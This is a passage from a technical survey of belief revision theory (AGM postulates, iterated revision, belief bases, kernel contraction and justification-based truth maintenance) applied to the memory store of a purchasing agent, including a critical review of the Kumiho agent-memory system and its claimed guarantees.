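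If φ is not a logical truth, a sentence ψ in K survives contraction by φ exactly when φ < φ∨ψ, meaning that "φ or ψ" is strictly more entrenched than φ. In the supplier example, the audit result b survives the loss of a if "a or b" is more entrenched than a. Since "a or b" and ¬a together imply b, the test in effect checks whether the system would keep b if it learned that a was false. Rott found a simpler test, φ < ψ, which gives different contractions but the same revisions.

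Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that entrenchment-based contractions are exactly those that satisfy all eight contraction postulates. An equivalent result for revision uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions that make every sentence either true or false. An operation satisfies all eight revision postulates if and only if it can be defined from a plausibility ranking of worlds, with ties allowed. The most plausible worlds are those in which everything in K is true. After revision by φ, the system believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds where φ is true.

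None of these theorems supplies the ranking. Gärdenfors suggests that laws of nature should usually outrank single facts because they explain more, but that gives little help in ranking claims from a registry and a regulator. Almeida and Casals observe that AGM offers limited guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts. The ranking is also demanding to produce, since the first three conditions imply that any two sentences are comparable. To get the sensible result in the supplier example, someone would have to rank "the certificate is valid or the supplier passed its audit" above "the certificate is valid", but not rank "the certificate is valid or the exemption applies" above it, and hardly anyone has considered views on such sentences.

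In practice, a company would probably start with a coarser rule, such as ranking regulators above registries on certificates, and derive the rest from it. For oversight, writing the rule down matters more than which rule the company picks. Without a written rule, the component that resolves conflicts will still favour some entries over others. If that component is a language model, that ordering will come from its weights, where the overseer cannot read it.

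### Revising more than once

A store receives many corrections, but the eight postulates cover only one at a time. They do not connect the ranking before a revision with the ranking after it. *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*, a formal treatment of the paper of the same name, includes small numerical counterexamples that show what can go wrong. One of them applies to the supplier. The table ranks each world, with 0 for the most plausible.

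| World | Before the notice | After the notice, bad ranking | After the notice, better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate valid, audit passed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Certificate valid, audit failed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Certificate invalid, audit passed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate invalid, audit failed | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At first the agent believes that the certificate is valid and that the supplier passed its audit. After the notice arrives, the agent believes under either ranking that the certificate is invalid and that the supplier passed. The next day the regulator says the certificate was valid after all. Under the bad ranking, the most plausible world with a valid certificate is now the one in which the supplier failed its audit, so the agent believes that the supplier failed, even though neither message mentioned the audit and each revision satisfies all eight postulates.

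Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates to exclude such behaviour. In these, K stands for the whole belief state, including its ranking, and the equations compare the resulting beliefs:

- DP1: if ψ implies φ, then (K\*φ)\*ψ = K\*ψ. A later, more specific input makes the earlier one redundant.
- DP2: if ψ implies ¬φ, then (K\*φ)\*ψ = K\*ψ. A later input that contradicts the earlier one cancels it.
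- DP3: if K\*ψ contains φ, so does (K\*φ)\*ψ. If the system would believe φ on learning ψ, hearing φ first does not spoil this.
- DP4: if K\*ψ does not contain ¬φ, neither does (K\*φ)\*ψ. Hearing φ first cannot turn ψ into a reason to reject φ.

Learning φ must preserve the ranking's order among the φ-worlds and among the ¬φ-worlds, and it must not lower any φ-world relative to a ¬φ-world. The bad ranking reverses the order of the two worlds in which the certificate is valid, so it violates DP2. The better ranking follows a rule that Camargo proposes, which moves all the worlds that contradict the input behind all those that agree with it and keeps the order within each group. With that ranking, the regulator's apology restores the original beliefs.

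The first version of these postulates, from 1994, was inconsistent with AGM (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020). Darwiche and Pearl repaired it in 1997 by having revision operate on belief states, which include more than the current beliefs. Two systems can then hold the same beliefs and respond differently to the same correction. An overseer who reads only the entries cannot tell them apart, so she also needs access to the ranking. The ranking is hard to record as ordinary entries, such as "if the certificate were invalid, the supplier could still be used". Gärdenfors proved that a belief set cannot contain all such conditionals, read as statements about how the system would revise, without violating plausible postulates for revision.

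The four postulates still permit strange results. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees an animal that looks like a bird, then sees that it is red. An expert then examines it and concludes that it isn't a bird. The observer should still believe that it is red, but natural revision, which satisfies all four postulates and changes the ranking as little as possible, makes him give up that belief. To prevent this, Jin and Thielscher propose a further postulate, Independence, under which (K\*φ)\*ψ must contain φ if K\*ψ does not contain ¬φ. If the observer had heard only that the animal was not a bird, he would have had no reason to think it was not red, so he should keep his belief that it is red. Lexicographic revision, at the opposite extreme from natural revision, keeps each new input unless a later one logically contradicts it. Jin and Thielscher think this is arguably suitable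 only when the system has full confidence in its evidence, which is also a reason for caution about Camargo's rule.

DP2 can also make a system forget a claim that nobody has disputed. Suppose the regulator issues one notice that two suppliers' certificates are invalid, and the store previously held nothing about the second. The regulator then withdraws the claim about the first. This contradicts the notice as a whole, so DP2 requires the system to believe what it would have believed without the notice, and the system forgets that the second certificate is invalid. If the writer enters the two claims as separate inputs, Independence ensures that the second survives. How the writer divides a document into sentences can therefore matter as much as the revision rule.

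Rohit Parikh also proposed that a revision should affect only the parts of a belief set that share vocabulary with the input, so that news about a certificate cannot change beliefs about steel prices. This is compatible with the original AGM postulates, but Aravanis and colleagues found that it conflicts with Darwiche and Pearl's. The conflict is a problem for anyone building a belief store, because both requirements seem sensible. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) extends the AGM framework to several agents with beliefs about one another. Its version of full meet revision satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates and all but one of the adapted postulates for repeated revision.

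### The assumption of perfect logic

AGM works with belief sets, so it assumes that the believer is a perfect logician, which no person or program is. Almeida and Casals note that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Approximate methods exist, but they may not satisfy the postulates.

Levi replies that a belief set describes what someone is committed to believing, which is usually far more than they do believe. This suits a belief store fairly well, since an overseer can hold the purchasing agent to the consequences of its entries, much as Hamblin's dialogue rules do. But a commitment that nobody has worked out does not guide action. Levi's reading also does not help when nobody has noticed a contradiction, since the contradiction commits the store to everything.

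A more radical complaint is that postulates are the wrong kind of theory. Another paper called *Belief Revision*, from the website of the philosopher John Pollock, argues that such theories are too abstract and ignore aspects of rational thought that any true principle of revision would have to mention. Adding postulates, as Darwiche and Pearl did, would not answer this objection. Gärdenfors describes a related divide between coherence theories, which consider only how beliefs fit together, and foundations theories, which track the reasons for each belief and discard beliefs that no longer have any. AGM belief sets belong to the coherence side. This is probably their greatest weakness for oversight, because an overseer usually wants to know why the system believes something as well as whether its beliefs are consistent.

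### Degrees of belief

In AGM a system believes a sentence, believes its negation, or has no view. Entrenchment affects what it gives up, but the belief set does not show that the agent is nearly certain of one entry and only fairly confident of another. Bayesian models represent belief by probabilities. When the system learns s, its new probability for any statement x is

p′(x) = p(s ∧ x) / p(s)

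Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.98 that a certificate is valid. It also estimates that a revocation notice would arrive in 90 percent of cases where the certificate is invalid, and by mistake in 0.1 percent of cases where it is valid. When a notice arrives, the probability that the certificate is invalid becomes 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.00098), or about 95 percent. This result, which AGM cannot express, takes account of both sources without rejecting either, and the agent can still change its mind if the regulator says the notice was a mistake.

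This approach requires someone to supply the error rates, which is at least as hard as supplying an entrenchment order. Twenty yes-or-no statements have over a million combinations of truth values, and each combination needs a probability unless designers assume that many of the statements are independent. Learning s also gives s a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0, so the formula cannot handle later news that s is false without dividing by zero. The agent in the example avoids this by learning only that a notice arrived. If it treated ¬a itself as the input, it could never use the formula to accept a later correction, whereas AGM handles such corrections well.

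A store with probabilities also needs a rule for which statements the system accepts. If the system accepts every statement with a probability above some threshold, it can accept two statements but not their conjunction. With a threshold of 0.95, this happens when each statement has a probability of 0.96 and their conjunction has 0.94. If the two statements were that the supplier met each of two conditions, and the exemption required both, the system would accept that each condition was met but not that the supplier qualified.

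Hannes Leitgeb's more complex criterion avoids this. It uses a group of worlds, each more probable than all the worlds outside the group combined, and the system accepts every statement that is true in all of them. The accepted statements are always logically consistent, but they can include one with a probability of only 0.51. What the system accepts also depends on how finely its designers divide up the possibilities.

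Probability and AGM are partly compatible. Sven Ove Hansson has shown that if full beliefs are those with a probability equal or infinitely close to 1, then for consistent inputs the changes in full belief are exactly the AGM revisions. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions are a more practical compromise. They grade worlds with whole numbers, as in the table above, and his rule for changing the numbers satisfies all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates.

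The agent still has to state on a customs form whether the exemption applies, whatever numbers the store holds. The company could set the threshold by weighing the consequences of a false claim against those of paying an unnecessary tariff, but the threshold would then differ from one decision to the next. An overseer who read in the store that the certificate had a 0.05 probability of being valid would also need to know the threshold to predict what the agent would write.

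## Revising a finite store

The store in the supplier example holds five entries, but the belief set that follows from them is infinite. In the 1990s Sven Ove Hansson worked out a theory of revision for finite stores, in which the system changes its belief base and then derives the consequences. The base contains the statements that the system holds independently. Everything else it believes is derived from the base and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, not worth keeping for its own sake. A derived belief disappears when it loses its support in the base.

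Revising a base handles the regulator's notice much better than revising the belief set. Full meet revision of the belief set left only ¬a and its consequences, and partial meet revision allowed 63 results even with the company's rules fixed. Suppose the system instead revises the base {a, b, a → q, b → q, a → d}. It first has to give up a. The other four entries do not imply a, so the only remainder is the base without a, and nothing has to be ranked. After adding ¬a, the system believes that the supplier passed its audit and may be used, and it has no belief about the exemption.

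### Why equivalent bases can change differently

The belief set Cn({a, a → q}) had three possible revisions by ¬a, depending on the selection function. Three different bases generate this set, and each leads to a different one of the three results.

| Base | After revision by ¬a | Belief about using the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| {a, a → q} | {¬a, a → q} | No view |
| {a, q} | {¬a, q} | It may be used |
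| {a, a ↔ q} | {¬a, a ↔ q} | It may not be used |

Before the notice, the three systems would give the same answer to every question about a and q, but they should react differently to the notice itself. In the second base, someone approved the supplier independently of its certificate. In the third, the company's rule makes a certificate necessary as well as sufficient. AGM can reproduce all three reactions, but only by pairing the same belief set with a different selection function for each.

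Some computer scientists regarded this as a defect. Nebel (1991), in *Belief Revision and Default Reasoning*, quotes Winslett's complaint that base revision has a "morbid sensitivity to the syntax" of a description, and Dalal's principle that how a belief set is written should make no difference. Nebel replies that people want to preserve certain sentences because they consider them more valuable or better justified than an equivalent set of others, not because of their wording.

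The reply is convincing if each entry is a statement that somebody vouched for, but a language model writing the entries does not guarantee this. If the model combines the registry's listing and the audit result in a single entry, a ∧ b, the regulator's notice removes both. If it enters its own conclusion q as a separate fact, q stays in the store even after a and b have been removed. An overseer therefore needs the model to follow a convention, such as writing one sourced statement per entry and marking derived conclusions as derived.

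A system can also repair a base that contains both a and ¬a, because the base still has its separate entries, whereas an inconsistent belief set preserves no trace of the earlier beliefs. Hansson's external revision uses this by adding the new sentence first and removing the conflict afterwards.

### Kernels and incisions

The system again has to choose which entries to remove when several support the statement it must give up. Suppose a purchasing manager suspends the supplier's approval without banning the supplier. The system must then contract by q. If we leave out the tariff rule for now, the base is B = {a, b, a → q, b → q}.

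A q-kernel is a subset of B that implies q and has no smaller subset that does. Here there are two, {a, a → q} and {b, b → q}. An incision function, σ, picks at least one entry from each kernel, and kernel contraction removes whatever it picks. With B⫫φ for the set of all φ-kernels, the definition is

B ÷ φ = B without the entries in σ(B⫫φ)

Each kernel is a complete reason for q, stated in entries an overseer can read. If she sees both kernels, she knows that deleting the certificate entry will not remove q, because the audit still supports it.

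The same base has four remainders, one for each way of removing a single entry from each kernel.

| What remains | What the system gives up | What an overseer would read |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | Both rules | The certificate is valid and the supplier passed its audit, but neither is enough for approval |
| {a, b → q} | The audit result and the certificate rule | The certificate is valid but not enough; a passed audit would be enough, but the store records none |
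| {b, a → q} | The certificate listing and the audit rule | The supplier passed its audit, which is not enough; a valid certificate would be, but the store records none |
| {a → q, b → q} | Both facts | Either fact would be enough, but the store records neither |

With the tariff rule back in the base, the exemption survives in the first two cases but not in the other two. The manager's suspension could therefore end a tariff exemption the manager never mentioned.

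If the company does not allow revisions to its rules, only the last remainder is left. The store then loses a registry listing and an audit report that nobody has questioned, and an overseer who reads it a month later may think that nobody audited the supplier. Recording the suspension as a new fact and writing an exception into the rules would be better, but contraction can't do this because it only removes entries.

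Partial meet contraction also works on bases. In this example, the 15 ways to select from the four remainders produce the same nine results as incision functions. But kernel contraction sometimes allows more results. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (Booth, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) repeats an example of Hansson's in which the base is {a, a ∨ b, a ↔ b} and the system contracts by a ∧ b. The kernels are {a, a ↔ b} and {a ∨ b, a ↔ b}. Removing a ↔ b would break both, but an incision function may also select a ∨ b, which leaves only {a}. No partial meet contraction gives that result. The extra loss does no harm at first, since a still implies a ∨ b. But if the system later gives up a, it also loses a ∨ b, which was originally a separate entry.

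Two postulates express the difference. Both apply when contraction by φ removes an entry ψ:

- Relevance: there is a set B′, with B ÷ φ ⊆ B′ ⊆ B, that does not imply φ but does imply it once ψ is added.
- Core-Retainment: there is a set B′ ⊆ B that does not imply φ but does imply it once ψ is added.

Core-Retainment allows the system to remove any entry that helps imply φ in some combination of entries. Relevance also depends on what the system keeps. In Hansson's example, Core-Retainment allows the system to remove a ∨ b because a ∨ b and a ↔ b together imply a ∧ b. Relevance does not allow this removal, because the system keeps a and no suitable B′ contains a.

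Hansson proved that an operation on a base B is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies Success, Inclusion, Relevance and Uniformity. Uniformity means that if the subsets of B that imply φ are exactly those that imply ψ, contracting by either gives the same result. Replacing Relevance with Core-Retainment gives exactly the kernel contractions. Booth and colleagues favour kernel contraction, partly because it is equivalent to a construction of their own that starts from remainders. Relevance seems the better standard for a store meant for oversight, since an overseer may have to explain any needless deletion.

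### The dispute over Recovery

Under the Recovery postulate, adding a deleted sentence back restores every belief that was lost in deleting it. In Hansson's best-known counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (t). A friend then tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, s ∨ t. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. She should believe s ∨ t again, but Recovery also restores s and t, and she has no new reason to believe either one.

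The cause is the conditional (s ∨ t) → s. She never considered it, but it is in her belief set because she believed s, which implies it. Any set that implies s ∨ t with the help of this conditional also implies it without, so every remainder keeps the conditional, and s follows when s ∨ t returns. The same mechanism produces odder results. Suppose someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. If they then learn that he is a shoplifter, they must believe again that he is a mass murderer.

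There are still good reasons to accept Recovery for belief sets. It fits many ordinary cases, such as a person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it. Without it, the other five basic postulates would permit an operation that discarded everything except logical truths whenever it had to give up a belief. Core-Retainment, the obvious replacement, looks weaker but implies Recovery on belief sets. Rott's simpler entrenchment test, φ < ψ, avoids Recovery, but it means that for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them requires losing the other. If a scholar could drop her belief about where her car is parked and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she could not drop the belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about her car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes finding a plausible contraction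 for belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

A defender of Recovery can add that the Cleopatra story relies on information a belief set lacks, namely that both claims came from the same discredited book. That seems right, but it also suggests that Recovery is unsuitable for a store that records where its entries came from.

Recovery fails on belief bases, where Relevance instead prevents needless losses. If the reader's base is {s, t}, contracting by s ∨ t removes both entries, and adding s ∨ t back restores neither. This result is intuitive, but it means that overseers cannot undo a deletion by re-entering the deleted statement. Suppose the system responds to the manager's suspension by giving up a and b, and the manager then lifts the suspension by entering q. The supplier is approved again, but the store still lacks the certificate, the audit and the tariff exemption. A store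 built on a base needs a log of withdrawn entries and a separate command that restores them.

### What revision costs to compute

The difficulty of AGM revision depends on how the system chooses what to give up, so Almeida and Casals's description of it as co-NP-complete is too coarse. Complexity theorists usually measure this difficulty by how hard it is to decide whether a given sentence follows from the revised beliefs. In propositional logic, deciding whether a sentence follows from a set of beliefs is already co-NP-complete without any revision. To measure the additional difficulty, theorists imagine a solver that instantly decides whether a set of sentences can all be true together, and count how often a fast program would have to call it. The class Θ₂ᵖ allows a number of calls that grows with the logarithm of the input's size, and Δ₂ᵖ allows any polynomial number. Π₂ᵖ is probably harder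 than both. A typical problem in it requires using the solver to check every one of a huge number of candidates.

| Operator | How it chooses | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized meet base revision | Finds the remainders that keep the most high-priority entries, and accepts what follows from all of them | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| "When in doubt, throw it out" | Keeps only the entries that all the remainders share | Π₂ᵖ-hard |
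| Linear base revision | Works down a list of priority classes and skips any class that would cause a contradiction | Complete for polynomial time with a linear number of solver calls |
| Cut base revision | Works down the same list and stops at the first contradiction | In Θ₂ᵖ |
| Dalal's revision | Accepts what holds in the worlds that fit the input and differ from the old beliefs on the fewest facts | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
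| A sequence of lexicographic revisions | Gives each later input priority over earlier ones | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |

The first four results are in Nebel (1994), *Base Revision Operations and Schemes*, which draws on earlier work by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob for the hardest cases. The result for Dalal's operator is in *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017), and the result for sequences is in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021).

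Part of the difficulty is that there can be so many remainders. Suppose a store lists thirty suppliers as holding both a national and a European certificate, and a regulator reports that each holds exactly one. If all the entries have the same priority, there are 2³⁰ remainders, or more than a billion.

The operators that need less computation avoid this by removing more. Suppose the company puts its rules in the top class and the registry's listing and the audit result together in the second. When ¬a arrives, cut base revision keeps only the rules, so the system needlessly loses b and q. Linear base revision does the same with this ranking, but removes only a if each entry has its own rank. Nebel proved that both operators satisfy all eight revision postulates and that a ranking of the entries is enough to generate a full entrenchment order. This makes AGM's preferences much easier to supply,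 since an overseer only has to rank the five entries in the supplier store, not every disjunction that follows from them.

Restricting the language to Horn sentences also helps. A Horn sentence is a fact, a denial, or a rule that leads from one or more facts to a single conclusion. Every entry in the supplier example is one, including ¬a. A program can check the consequences of Horn sentences in polynomial time, which makes cut base revision polynomial as well. Eiter and Gottlob found that revision is also polynomial for several operators that compare possible worlds, if the base and the input are Horn and the input's length has a fixed limit. *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* points out that the result may no longer be Horn, so the next revision can lose the polynomial bound.

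Horn form alone does not make revision tractable, since without a limit on the input, Dalal's revision stays Θ₂ᵖ-complete even if the sentences are Horn and have at most two basic statements per clause. Cleaning up the revision history can also be hard. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) gives a polynomial algorithm for its forgetting problem with two Horn lexicographic revisions, but the problem is coNP-hard with an unlimited number of them. The outlook is fairly good for a purchasing agent, though, because its base consists of facts and simple rules, and most corrections, like the regulator's notice, concern one fact.

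### Kumiho and the strength of its guarantees

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) avoids most of these drawbacks by using a much weaker logic. It describes Kumiho, a memory system for AI agents sold by the company that employs the paper's only author. Kumiho stores each item as a chain of versions that it never overwrites, and a movable tag marks the current one. Each version consists of ground triples, which give an item, a field and a value, such as ⟨certificate, summary, "valid"⟩. To revise, the system adds a version, links it to the one it supersedes, and moves the tag. To contract, it removes the tag or hides the item from searches. The old versions remain as the log that a store without Recovery needs, so a person can see what the system believed on a given date and restore an earlier version by moving the tag back.

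Park says Kumiho satisfies five of the basic revision postulates (all but Closure), as well as Relevance and Core-Retainment. Kumiho deliberately rejects Recovery, and Park leaves open whether it satisfies superexpansion and subexpansion. An automated test suite created beliefs in a fresh graph, changed them and checked the results against the postulates. Kumiho passed all 49 scenarios, including ten rapid revisions of one item and chains of dependent items.

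However, the postulates require very little in this logic. No triple implies or contradicts another, and Park acknowledges that the logic has "essentially no inferential structure". The only kernel for a triple is the triple itself, so an incision function has nothing to choose. Relevance and Core-Retainment then require only deleting that triple and nothing else, which an ordinary table with one fact per row could satisfy.

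Kumiho doesn't always meet even this standard. A version can hold several triples, and contraction removes the tag from the whole version. If the writer stores the registry's listing and the audit result together, giving up a also removes b. This violates Relevance, because adding b to a set of independent triples can never restore a. Park concedes this in the proof but treats being stored together as a sufficient connection, which Hansson's postulate does not. Park's statement of Relevance also omits the requirement that B′ contain everything the system kept, and without that requirement the postulate is only Core-Retainment. Storing one triple per item, an option Park mentions, would prevent such losses.

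The treatment of conflicts has a similar gap. In the paper's main example, a user who preferred warm colours now prefers cool ones, and Kumiho replaces the old triple. But the proof of Consistency relies on the claim that different triples never contradict each other. If so, the new preference is compatible with the old one, and Vacuity requires the system to keep both. The logic would need a rule that a person has only one colour preference at a time, and Park says the logic cannot express rules of this kind. Replacing the old preference is sensible, but the postulates do not justify it. The 49 tests show that the software behaves as its author intended in those cases, but they can't fix a gap in the definitions.

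The lack of inference matters more for the supplier. Suppose the store contains a, b and the two rules, and an overseer asks Kumiho to give up q. Kumiho finds no version containing q and changes nothing. Park describes this as a deliberate choice to keep contraction fast. If the writer has also stored d, it can link d to a with a dependency record, and a separate operation will list d for review once a is superseded. But d stays among the current beliefs until the agent acts on that list.

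Retrieval can also undo a correct revision. In one deployment, a user changed a favourite colour from blue to black. A later search returned both versions and ranked blue higher, although the formal model excludes superseded versions from searches. The agent had instructions to prefer the newer memory, so the outcome depended on whether the language model followed them.

Park also tested Kumiho on LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark of 401 questions in which a system must connect a remark to something relevant from an earlier conversation. With GPT-4o as the answering model, Kumiho got 93.3 percent right. The LoCoMo-Plus team repeated the test and got a result in the mid-80s. The paper's abstract attributes all the remaining errors to the answering model, which fabricated answers despite receiving the correct context, but the detailed breakdown attributes only 21 of the 27 errors to this. In the other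 six, the system retrieved nothing relevant. In one case the model had a memory that a user had given up sugar because it made her sluggish. When asked about her new enthusiasm for desserts, the model mentioned this memory but invented a dairy-free ice cream recipe that matched her cheerful tone. Better revision rules would not have prevented those 21 errors, because the model already had the right entry in its prompt.

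## Justification-based truth maintenance

A belief base lets a system work out which conclusions still follow after a change, but it doesn't record how the system reached them. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) keeps that record. According to McAllester's 1990 survey, *Truth Maintenance*, its most influential idea was to give belief maintenance its own module. A separate reasoning program draws conclusions and passes them to the module with their reasons, and the module works out which conclusions currently have adequate support. The module does not check whether anything is true, and Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, calls "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance".

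### Nodes and justifications

Each statement has a node, and each justification records one reason for accepting a node. A justification ⟨I | O → c⟩ consists of an in-list I, an out-list O and a consequent c. The system must accept c if it accepts every node in I and no node in O. The system labels accepted nodes "in" and all others "out". "Out" means only that the system has no adequate reason to accept the statement, so a and ¬a have separate nodes, and both can be out at once.

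| In-list | Out-list | Consequent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | a | The registry lists the certificate as valid |
| Empty | Empty | b | An auditor reports that the supplier passed |
| a | Empty | q | A valid certificate is enough to use the supplier |
| b | Empty | q | A passed audit is enough to use the supplier |
| a | Empty | d | A valid certificate brings the tariff exemption |

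A justification with two empty lists makes its consequent a premise, which stays in until someone removes the justification. The company's rules have become justifications here, so the system can no longer treat them as entries open to doubt.

The out-list allows exceptions, which contraction could not add. To handle the purchasing manager's suspension of the supplier, the company can put a node for "the supplier is suspended" in the out-lists of both justifications for q. Entering the suspension makes q out and leaves a, b and d unchanged. When the manager lifts the suspension, q comes back in.

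### Relabelling after a withdrawal

Doyle described his algorithm only informally. *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017) restates the algorithm's core as pseudocode and adds a procedure for removing justifications. For each node that is in, the program stores one valid justification as the node's current support. Suppose the current support for q is the certificate, and the company withdraws the registry's listing.

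1. The program deletes the justification for a. If a had been out already, or if its current support had been a different justification, the program would stop here.
2. It follows the stored supports forward from a, finds q and d, and marks all three nodes as unknown. The audit result b keeps its label.
3. It looks for labels that it can now determine. No justification for a remains, so a is out. The certificate no longer supports q, but b does, so q is in with b as its new support. The only justification for d requires a, so d is out, and the program records a as the node that blocks it.
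4. If any nodes were still unknown, the program would have to choose labels for them. In this case there are none.

Marking nodes as unknown prevents conclusions from being kept only because they justify each other. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) describes a simpler method, which follows the justifications forward and leaves unchanged any node that has another justification. Suppose the company keeps an approved list of all suppliers it may use, and treats a supplier's place on the list as a reason to use that supplier. If the company withdraws both a and b, the simpler method keeps q because of the list and keeps the supplier on the list because of q. Beck's procedure marks q and the supplier's place on the list as unknown, finds no independent support for either, and labels both out. A purchasing agent that treats its own earlier summaries as evidence could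 easily create a loop like this.

### Admissible models

Beck calls the set of nodes that are in a model. A justification is valid in a model M if M contains every node in its in-list and none in its out-list. Three definitions describe a correct labelling:

- M is closed if it contains the consequent of every justification that is valid in M.
- M is founded if its nodes have an order in which each one has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier nodes.
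- M is admissible if it is both closed and founded.

After the withdrawal, {b, q} is admissible. The set {b} is not closed, because b justifies q, and {b, q, d} is not founded, because nothing justifies d. Foundedness prevents d from surviving the loss of its only support, which AGM contraction of a belief set allowed. A network whose out-lists are all empty has exactly one admissible model.

Out-lists can create more than one. Beck gives a network with three justifications, which we can read as follows:

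- ⟨f | ∅ → e⟩: the certificate is revoked (e) if the regulator's file is current (f).
- ⟨∅ | g → f⟩: the regulator's file is current unless the registry's file is current (g).
- ⟨∅ | e → g⟩: the registry's file is current unless the certificate is revoked.

One admissible model is {e, f}. Without g, the program accepts f and therefore e, and e blocks g. The other is {g}, in which g blocks f and leaves e without support. Which model the program reaches can depend on the order in which the justifications arrive. If the third arrives first, the program accepts g before anything can block it, but if it arrives last, the program has already accepted e, which blocks g. Two purchasing agents with identical justifications could therefore reach different conclusions about the certificate, so an overseer needs to see the labels as well as the justifications.

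Other networks have no admissible model. The simplest contains only ⟨∅ | x → x⟩, or x ← not x in logic programming notation. If x is out, the justification is valid and x must be in, but if x is in, the justification fails and nothing supports x. This is an odd loop, which passes through an odd number of out-lists. Beck's algorithm labels x in and records it as its own support. A company could create an odd loop by accident if one rule allowed it to use any supplier not under review and another put every supplier it may use under review. On that two-node network, the algorithm resets both nodes repeatedly and never finishes.

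Charles Elkan translated each justification into a rule of a logic program, so that the network's admissible models became the program's answer sets, the standard notion of a solution for such programs. He showed that deciding whether a network has any admissible model is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The problem remains NP-complete when the network already has an admissible model and someone adds a single justification. Beck adds that the algorithm's results match the answer sets only if there are no odd loops.

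The difficulty comes from the out-lists. According to Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), an update without them takes time at most cubic in the number of beliefs that appear in the reasons, and usually much less. McAllester describes a faster method, Boolean constraint propagation, which takes linear time but misses some conclusions. For example, it does not derive Q from "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q". A company could keep exceptions and avoid most of the difficulty by rejecting any justification that completes a loop through an out-list, because a network without such loops always has exactly one admissible model. The suspension rule would pass this test.

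### Contradictions and backtracking

Nothing so far prevents the system from accepting both a and ¬a, because the program attaches no meaning to its nodes. Doyle wrote in 1983 that it does not maintain consistency of beliefs "in any important sense". For the system to treat the two as contradictory, someone has to declare a contradiction node and give it a justification with a and ¬a in the in-list.

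If that node comes in, the program starts dependency-directed backtracking, which Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman published in 1977. It replaced chronological backtracking, which Shapiro illustrates with a store of 100 assertions in which adding the 101st reveals a contradiction. Chronological backtracking withdraws the 100th assertion, then the 99th, and so on until the contradiction disappears, even if the 100th had nothing to do with it. Dependency-directed backtracking follows the justifications back from the contradiction and considers only the assumptions the contradiction depends on.

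For Doyle, an assumption is a node that the system accepts through a justification with a non-empty out-list. The program picks an assumption that does not depend on other assumptions and defeats it by adding a justification for a node in its out-list. It never removes premises or reasons, so a contradiction that rests only on premises stays in. This would happen if the writer entered both the registry's a and the regulator's ¬a as premises. To avoid it, the writer should enter as premises only that the registry lists the certificate and that the regulator sent a notice. The two claims about the certificate then become assumptions:

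- a, if the registry lists the certificate, unless the listing is wrong
- ¬a, if the regulator sent a notice, unless the notice is wrong

Suppose the program defeats a. It adds a justification for "the listing is wrong", with ¬a in the in-list, and a, d and the contradiction all go out. The store still shows what both sources reported. If the regulator then withdraws the notice, ¬a loses its support, "the listing is wrong" goes out, and a and d come back in without anyone having to consult a log or restore anything by hand.

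But the program could equally have defeated ¬a. Its choice depends on the structure of the arguments, not on which source is more reliable. Shapiro notes that truth maintenance systems are good at finding possible culprits, but that how to choose among them is much less clear. SNeBR, a system he helped develop, leaves that choice to the user.

Beck leaves backtracking out of his formal account because the enlarged network can have admissible models that were not admissible for the original. The added justification also creates a problem for audit. Nobody reported that the listing was wrong, but an overseer who read the justification a month later might take it for a finding about the registry, so the store should mark it as the program's own addition.

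### What an overseer can ask

According to Shapiro, a user should be able to ask which statements led to a given one, ask which conclusions came from it, and delete it along with everything that depends on it. To explain q, the program follows the justifications backwards and finds a and b. It should show both, not just the current support. Following the justifications forwards from a leads to q and d, although only d would fall. To find out what would actually fall, the program has to relabel a trial copy of the network. (Assumption-based systems avoid this by holding several sets of assumptions at once.)

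The network cannot show whether a recorded reason supports its conclusion. In Shapiro's account, the reasoning program sends each new conclusion with its justifications and the truth maintenance system records them, but no logical principle connects the conclusion to its justifications. If a language model gave the price of steel as a second reason for the exemption, d would stay in after the certificate lapsed, and the labels would still form an admissible model. Similarly, if the exemption also requires a trade agreement to be in force but the writer leaves this out of the in-list, d stays in when the agreement ends. The recorded reason may also differ from what led the model to its conclusion. Finally, a model that reads the store may go on asserting d after d's label changes.

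Logic-based truth maintenance, which McAllester developed in 1978, reduces the first problem by storing the rule itself with each justification, so that a program can check the step. A company could also reject any justification that does not apply one of its written rules. This would exclude the price of steel and, if the written rule mentioned the trade agreement, catch that it was missing, but it would not catch a false listing in the registry.

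### Whether an agent should keep its reasons

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent needs to keep track of its reasons. Gilbert Harman (1986) and Gärdenfors (1990) sided with coherence theories and criticised foundations theories, using Doyle's system as their main example. Doyle replied to them in a 1992 paper.

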